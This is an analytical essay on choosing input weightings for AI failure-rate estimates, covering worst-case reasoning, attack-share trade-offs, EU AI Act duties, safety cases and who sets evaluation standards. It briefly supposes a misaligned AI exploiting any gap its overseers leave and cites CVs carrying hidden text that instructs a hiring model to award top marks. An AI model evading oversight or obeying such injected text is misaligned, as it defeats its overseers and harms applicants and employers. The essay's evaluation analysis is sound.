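### Reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for this assumption, which he thinks people often confuse. Not all of these reasons support a claim about a finished model.

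| Reason for assuming the worst | Bearing on a claim about a finished model |
|---|---|
| Someone is optimising against you | Applies if attackers choose the inputs or the model picks its moment |
| Most of the available options are bad | Affects the odds that training produced a bad model, not the weights on inputs |
| A solution to the hardest case also works in easier ones | Useful for designing defences and proofs, but no evidence that the hardest case will occur |
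| Effort achieves most in certain bad scenarios | None, because it concerns where to direct research |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | Applies, but only as far as their probabilities add up |
| People tend to be too optimistic | A reason to raise the estimated failure rate under any weighting |

Shlegeris mainly contrasts an adversary with a process that merely might go wrong. A misaligned AI trying to get past its overseers will use any gap they leave, so it matters whether a gap exists. Training is not aimed at producing a harmful model, so the risk depends on how common harmful models are among those it could produce. The same contrast applies to inputs. Ordinary users are not looking for "qzvkfwxjtb", so it matters how often they happen to type it, while for attackers it matters whether the string exists and whether they can find it. Shlegeris accepts that showing attackers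 can't find it is a possible rebuttal, as is evidence that nobody is selecting for bad outcomes.

Eavesdroppers usually do not read every message, but cryptographers assume they do because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure in milder conditions. Similarly, a model that passes a worst-case test is safe under every distribution over the tested inputs. But a model that fails the test may still be adequate for users who will never send the failing input.

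The argument about where to focus effort is easily mistaken for evidence that disaster is likely. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster rises with research progress along a logistic curve. A small amount of progress then changes that chance about 25 times as much when the chance of disaster is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may therefore sensibly work on scenarios worse than the ones they expect. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of whether things will go badly from where to focus effort. A claim about a model's safety concerns only the first question.

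Unlikely scenarios matter because there can be many of them. If 100 independent things could go wrong, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one does is 9.5 percent. That is a good reason not to dismiss them one by one, but it doesn't justify assuming that all of them will happen.

### The case for equal weights

Weighting inputs by use requires a forecast of what people will send, and weighting them by danger requires a forecast of what attackers will try. Equal weighting requires only a definition of the input space, which stays the same when users change their habits and is simple enough for mathematical analysis.

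Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, give a formal argument for weighting inputs equally. They consider every distribution whose entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, is within a given amount of the maximum. Suppose we know only a classifier's error rate under one distribution, and that rate is below one half. They prove that the worst error rate the classifier could have under any of these distributions is lowest if the known rate is for the uniform distribution.

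A model can have a low failure rate on a test but fail on a large part of the input space if the test draws few inputs from that part. For example, if a space has ten equally large regions and a test draws only 1 percent of its inputs from one of them, a model with a 1 percent failure rate could fail on that entire region, a tenth of the space. If the test were uniform, a 1 percent failure rate would mean that the model fails on exactly 1 percent of the space.

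This guarantee weakens quickly as use becomes less even. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million under the uniform distribution. Spreading all the probability evenly over half of the inputs lowers the entropy by one bit. Another distribution with the same entropy puts 6.8 percent of its probability on the failing inputs and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so the model fails 68,000 times as often as it does under the uniform distribution.

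For text the gap is much larger. In the earlier example, only a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻⁵² of random 20-token prompts made sense throughout. If users send only sensible prompts, the bound from Loukas and colleagues falls below 100 percent only when the uniform failure rate is below that fraction. The researchers say their theorem matters less when there is information about future inputs, and a company with chat records has plenty of it. They also designed the approach for varied natural inputs, not for attacks.

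A worst-case claim holds however the model's use changes. A low average over equally weighted inputs is a weaker claim, and for text it also depends on whether one counts letters, tokens or meanings.

### Whether any distribution is the correct one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a medical question and wants to know the chance of a harmful answer. In the earlier hypothetical example, the model failed on one medical question in 1,000 but on only 1.1 in 100,000 prompts overall. Both figures are correct, and the question belongs to both groups. If it is in Portuguese and about a child's dose, it also belongs to two more groups, which may have different failure rates.

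Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect all informative theories of probability, not only the frequency theories with which it is usually associated. His solution is that a probability is always relative to a condition, so "the probability of X" is incomplete, like "to the left". This removes the puzzle about which rate is the real one. Hájek concedes that, in practice, someone who has to act still needs to know which probability to rely on.

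A failure rate always describes a model on a particular class of inputs, and no class is correct for every purpose. Evidence from medicine suggests that the class can matter more than the model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six deployment conditions. The deployment condition explained 43, 45 and 38 percent of the variation on three measures, while the model's family explained 9, 8 and 17 percent.

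Unlike a person's life, a prompt can be repeated, so evaluators can estimate q(x), the chance of a harmful reply to the exact prompt x, which is the narrowest class of input. For one user with one question, q(x) is the best measure of the risk. A release decision, however, concerns billions of prompts that nobody has written yet, and to average q(x) over them, evaluators must still choose how to weight them.

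*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when someone makes predictions about many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A company with a billion messages can measure separate rates for medical questions, Portuguese questions and their overlap, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each rate.

### Two models and the share of attacks

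Take two hypothetical models. Model A fails on one ordinary input in 10,000 and on 10 percent of attacks. Model B fails on one ordinary input in 100,000 and on 30 percent of attacks. If a share λ (lambda) of all inputs are attacks, their failure rates are

A: (1 − λ) · 0.0001 + λ · 0.1

B: (1 − λ) · 0.00001 + λ · 0.3.

B has the lower failure rate when 0.2 · λ is less than 0.00009 · (1 − λ), that is, when attacks are fewer than about one in 2,200 inputs. At that threshold, both models fail on about 14.5 in 100,000 inputs.

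This comparison treats every failure as equally bad. If a failure under attack does s times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 0.2 becomes 0.2 · s and the crossing point moves.

| Harm from a failure under attack, compared with an ordinary failure | B does less harm if attacks are rarer than about |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 220 |
| The same | 1 in 2,200 |
| 10 times | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 times | 1 in 220,000 |

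Suppose attacks make up one input in 10,000. Over 100 million prompts, A fails about 11,000 times, including 1,000 failures on attacks, and B fails about 4,000 times, including 3,000 on attacks. B looks much safer if every failure counts equally, but if a failure on an attack does 100 times the harm of any other failure, B does about 2.7 times as much harm as A.

Multiplying by severity is equivalent to changing the input distribution. With s at 100, attacks that make up 0.01 percent of inputs count as if they made up about 1 percent. Weighting by use and weighting by danger are therefore compatible as long as each harm has a finite severity and someone knows the share of attacks. *Online Learning 2* uses a deployment distribution for ordinary performance and a separate "risk distribution" that favours potentially catastrophic inputs, then combines the results using a number for risk tolerance.

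The share of attacks may also depend on the model, because attackers who learn that B is easier to break may attack it more. If one in 10,000 of A's inputs is an attack, B loses its lead once it receives about 3.3 times as many attacks as A, even if all failures are equally bad.

### Reporting several rates

A developer can publish a failure rate for each of several named distributions instead of choosing one set of weights. Kaur describes deployment as a mixture of ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks, and proposes a reporting template with a field for the distance between the test set and each part of the mixture. Current practice is far from this. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

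Separate rates let readers apply their own weights. A hospital whose staff are the only users might expect one attack in a million inputs, in which case A fails almost ten times as often as B. The operator of a public chatbot might expect one in 500, and then B fails twice as often as A. Neither buyer could see this difference if the only published figure were 14.5 in 100,000 for both models. If both models face the same mixture and one has the lower rate on every part of it, that model also has the lower overall rate under any weights, so readers can choose between the two without agreeing on weights.

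Each rate needs a unit as well as a name. The figures of 10 and 30 percent are rates per attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten breaks A 65 percent of the time and B 97 percent of the time, so A would look much less safe in a table of rates per attacker.

Estimating more rates also takes more testing. Of 100 separate 95 percent upper bounds, about five would be wrong on average. Keeping the chance of any error to 5 percent raises the upper bound after n tests with no failures from about 3/n (the rule of three) to about 7.6/n. Each bound then needs about 2.5 times as many tests to be as tight as the original one, so 100 bounds need about 250 times as many in total.

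When different rates favor different models, as they do for A and B, publishing the rates does not determine which model to release. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language model systems, gives a rule for combining them. The rule subtracts the expected cost of ordinary failures, along with costs such as computing and human review, from the value of the service. Harms that nobody can price have separate limits, which apply however valuable the service is.

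The result of applying such a rule to the two models depends on the limit. If the limit on successful attacks is 40 percent, both models pass, and the hospital should choose B. At 20 percent, only A passes, even though it would fail almost ten times as often as B in the hospital. At 5 percent, neither passes. Better measurements of A and B would show more precisely which limits each one meets, but not what the limit should be.

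## Who decides which inputs count

For most AI models, the developer picks the test prompts, runs the tests and decides what results are good enough for release. Benchmarks made by outsiders can also reflect developers' choices. HarmBench, for example, drew on AI companies' acceptable use policies.

Developers also hold the data that anyone else would need to choose better inputs. Users' conversations are private, so, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it. An outside critic can object to the mix of prompts in a test but usually can't show what the mix should have been.

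### How older fields make the choice

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) set out a systematic way to build an operational profile. Engineers start with the types of customer and user and work down to single operations, giving each a probability. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service in which two kinds of voice call and one kind of fax call have probabilities of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15. A team with time for 1,000 tests would give them 180, 170 and 150. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will still have had the most tests. But an operation that occurs once in 10,000 uses would get a tenth of a test, so the team has to add tests for rare operations whose failure would be serious.

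Makers of automated vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a vehicle should be able to drive itself. It might include certain city streets at up to 45 miles per hour and exclude snow. Medical devices in the United States have *indications for use*, which specify the condition that a device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. Both describe a set of situations but not how often each one occurs.

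| | Who writes it | Who approves it | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational profile | The developer's engineers, using data about customers | The developer, or a customer who makes it part of a contract | The reliability figure no longer applies |
| Operational design domain, in California | The manufacturer | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, when it grants a permit | The vehicle must not drive itself, so it hands over to a driver or comes to a safe stop |
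| Indications for use, in the US | The manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for devices that need its clearance or approval | Doctors may still use the device, but the manufacturer generally can't promote that use without a new FDA decision |

Like AI developers, carmakers and device makers define which inputs count for their own products, but a regulator can reject their definitions. A narrow definition also costs the company money. A carmaker that has no evidence about snow has to exclude snow from its definition, so its cars can't drive themselves in snow. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can test mainly in English and still sell the product in Brazil.

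A chatbot developer would also struggle to enforce a narrow domain. A self-driving car can detect snow and pull over, but a chatbot has to interpret a message to tell whether it is outside the domain, and the sender may be trying to mislead the chatbot.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act comes close to legally defining which inputs count. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use intended by its provider (usually the company that developed it), including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

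For a system that ranks job applicants, the intended purpose covers ordinary CVs, and foreseeable misuse plausibly covers CVs with hidden text that tells the model to give the applicant top marks. Neither term specifies how often such CVs arrive. The law therefore fixes something like the support of the reference distribution, meaning the set of possible inputs, and leaves the provider to set their probabilities.

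Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, must test the system to make sure it performs consistently for its intended purpose, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The provider must also estimate and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the article doesn't require consistent performance in those cases. Uses that nobody foresaw are covered only after release, when the provider must evaluate any further risks that its monitoring data reveal.

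White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of misuse for not explaining whose intention matters: the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's. The definition of intended purpose answers this by specifying the provider. The Act sets no threshold for how common a behaviour must be to count as "reasonably foreseeable", though a jailbreak that thousands of people have shared online presumably qualifies.

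The bigger weakness is that these testing duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but a customer's employee does so anyway. The employer might then count as the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the original provider must normally give such a new provider documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore move the duty to test on job applications from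 the original provider to an employer that knows far less about the model.

The same regulation closes this gap for one kind of harm. It adds a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if the provider intends that use, or if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards that require no significant technical modification. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by stating a narrow purpose, and some adversarial inputs count when judging whether the system complies.

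The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for listed uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

### What official guidance asks of evaluators

General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have separate rules. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendment did not defer them.

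Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers only models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Evaluations under the code should reflect both ordinary use and attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code as requiring that evaluators' efforts to draw out a dangerous ability match both what potential misusers could manage and the model's expected use, but the developer still decides what use to expect.

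The code also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions described in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer doesn't need them if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts.

Government evaluators give similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to make test conditions as close to real use as is practical. For a customer service product, that means similar prompts, a similar style of interaction and tasks of similar difficulty. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, the evaluator should instead adapt the prompts to the model, because a prompt that works badly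 reveals little about the model's abilities. Two evaluators with different aims could therefore both follow this advice and use different inputs for the same model.

The guidance leaves out red teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the failure rates behind safety claims come from such tests, so the advice on realistic conditions is least developed for the tests that matter most to those claims.

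In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark testing, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents as a step towards voluntary practices. In August NIST opened comments on a separate draft framework for designing AI evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the framework helps organisations build assessments around their own objectives instead of using one test for everyone. A hospital could then weight medical questions to match those its own staff ask. This helps a hospital choose a product, but it makes no one responsible for checking a developer's choice of inputs on the public's behalf.

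### Safety cases and their assumptions

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to advanced AI in six steps.

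1. Describe the AI systems and the setting in which they will operate.
2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about deployment.
4. Divide the whole into smaller subsystems.
5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Argue the same for the subsystems in combination.

In the third step, the developer must defend its choice of inputs. One assumption that Clymer and colleagues mention is that nobody can steal the model's parameters. Another is that companies with permission to train the model further will obey the terms of service. If thieves run the model without its safeguards, it may receive inputs that none of the tests covered.

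A doubtful assumption can matter more than all the test results. The chance of a catastrophe is at most the chance of one if the assumptions hold, plus the chance that they fail. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable limit. Suppose a developer assumes that the model's parameters won't leak, but there is a 1 percent chance that they will, and the developer can't say what would happen then. Testing under that assumption can't bring the upper bound below 1 percent, which is ten times the limit.

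Some safety engineers think AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without its rigor. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an AI Now Institute paper about military uses of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They contrast AI evaluation with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than testing vehicles in general. They argue that red teaming that ignores the context of use can't show that a model is safe for, say, selecting military targets.

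They also object to companies setting their own limits on risk. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept.

The complaint about missing context applies less to Clymer and colleagues, who require a description of the setting first. But for a general chatbot, an honest description of the setting includes nearly everything people might ask, so it rules out very few inputs. The complaint about limits is harder to answer. Clymer and colleagues say that a regulator or an industry committee could assess a safety case, and the two might accept very different levels of risk.

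Feakins and colleagues want to repair AI safety cases instead of dropping them. They argue that safety cases concentrate too much on release, and should start with development and continue until the system goes out of service. A developer that considers early on who will use a model can still change the training data. Feakins and colleagues also ask who should decide which hazards a safety case has to address.

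An opponent could help decide which inputs count. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that evaluators consider it alongside the developer's safety case. This would give the experts a formal opportunity to name inputs that the developer left out. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument would be useless for AI, where the developer controls so much of the evidence.

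### Four candidates

Developers know the most because they can see recent traffic and test a model before anyone else has it. They also sometimes publish embarrassing results, as OpenAI did when one of its forecasts turned out to be 21 times too low. But developers benefit when their models look safe, and they can choose a flattering mix of prompts without falsifying anything. Kaur considers this a conflict of interest that better methods cannot resolve.

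Independent evaluators have less to gain from a good result than developers do, though they may depend on developers for access. Even full access to a model's internal workings would not show them what users send. Kaur suggests that evaluators judge whether a test's size, coverage and checks on new kinds of prompt are adequate for the claim. They could do this largely from summaries of traffic. Existing efforts, including those of the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation METR, seem to Kaur to deal more with whether good behaviour carries over to new prompts than with sample size and the match to real use.

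Regulators have the best claim to settle questions of value because they answer to elected governments and can compel a company to hand over information, but they are slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first duties for high-risk systems will apply more than three years later. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations covered four successive models in eight months. If a regulator tried to approve every list of prompts, its approval would usually come after people had stopped using the model.

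The people a model can harm have the strongest interest in which inputs count, because an average can hide what happens to them. Suppose a chatbot fails on one message in 1,000 from the 1 percent of users who write in a minority language, and on one in 10,000 from everyone else. The minority's risk is ten times as high, but it raises the overall failure rate by only 9 percent. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen messages would include about 30 in that language. If none of them failed, the rule of three would show with 95 percent confidence only that the minority's failure rate was below about 10 percent.

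Other affected people send no messages. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a model read the application. Averages also don't show how harm is spread across people. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Starr's example of one person disabled for a year and 365 people each disabled for a day. The total time disabled is the same, but a society that gives weight to individual risk will consider the first case worse. Similarly, the failure rate per message is the same whether a model fails 365 people once each or one person 365 times.

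In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the draft and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. A consultation lets such groups object, but the agency still decides. Letting the groups decide would also raise problems, since they disagree with one another and it is hard to establish who speaks for users of a minority language. The weights given to each group's inputs also have to add up to one, so giving one group more weight leaves less for the rest. Publishing a separate failure rate for each group avoids that trade-off, provided someone pays for the extra tests.

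The choice can be divided among the candidates because it involves both facts and value judgements. Developers can use their records to measure how often people ask medical questions, and outsiders can check the result. Deciding how many ordinary errors are as bad as one wrong dose for a child is a value judgement. Under Starr's division of labour, public bodies that have heard from the people at risk would make that judgement and set the limits that follow from it. Developers would still do the measurement, which is what they do best, but would no longer choose the standard they have to meet.

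### Proposals for limiting the developer's discretion

Kaur recommends that developers record the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. The recommendation follows the example of medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to a requirement for trials with plans fixed in advance. A model that fails on one prompt in 200 has a 22 percent chance of getting through a test of 300 independent prompts without a failure. If the developer can run five such tests on different prompts and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one clean result rises to 72 percent. Advance registration prevents this kind of selection, as long as someone checks the published result against the plan. It doesn't fix a poor choice of inputs, because a developer can still register an unrepresentative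 test.

Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep sets of test prompts under controlled access, so that developers can't train on them. NIST has begun something similar. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. The programme starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, so its inputs are very different from those a chatbot receives.

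Keeping a test's prompts secret protects it from memorisation but doesn't make it realistic. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports calls for tests that are both secret and realistic. Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge how much weight the test gives each kind of input. An independent body could reduce that problem by keeping the prompts private but publishing the share of each topic and language and the rule for drawing prompts.

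To make test inputs more realistic, Sheahan and Carroll propose public collections of conversations from people who have agreed to share them. Developers would check these collections against their private traffic. WildChat is already a rough substitute for ordinary chats, but it is weak on long tasks with tools, so they particularly want new collections of those. Every company and critic could then test models on the same inputs. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it would give independent evaluators realistic inputs, which they lack. Its weakness is that only the developer can compare the collections with private traffic, though an auditor working inside the company could confirm the comparison without releasing anyone's messages. People who agree to publish their chats will probably still differ from those who don't, especially on sensitive subjects.

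All these measures describe use at one time, but use changes. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to withdraw approval at once if it doesn't. METR's (2025) outline of a developer's safety framework includes set points during development and deployment for a light or a full evaluation.

The main trigger in European law is instead a "substantial modification", which the AI Act defines as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for and that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. The definition does not cover a system that stays the same while its users start to ask for something new, though monitoring after release might still reveal the problem in a high-risk system. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. The exemption ends if a system's design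 later changes significantly, but not if only its inputs change.

A duty to retest could instead depend on the inputs. The hypothetical model from earlier fails on one general question in a million and one medical question in 1,000. If medical questions grow from 1 to 5 percent of traffic, its overall failure rate rises from 1.1 to about 5.1 in 100,000. The developer can calculate this without a new test, as long as the questions within each class stay the same. The developer needs a new test when people send a kind of input that the old one didn't include, such as medical scans.

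Someone has to notice when the inputs change. For a hosted chatbot, that is the developer or an auditor with access to its traffic. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, neither the developer nor anyone else who could order a retest sees the inputs.
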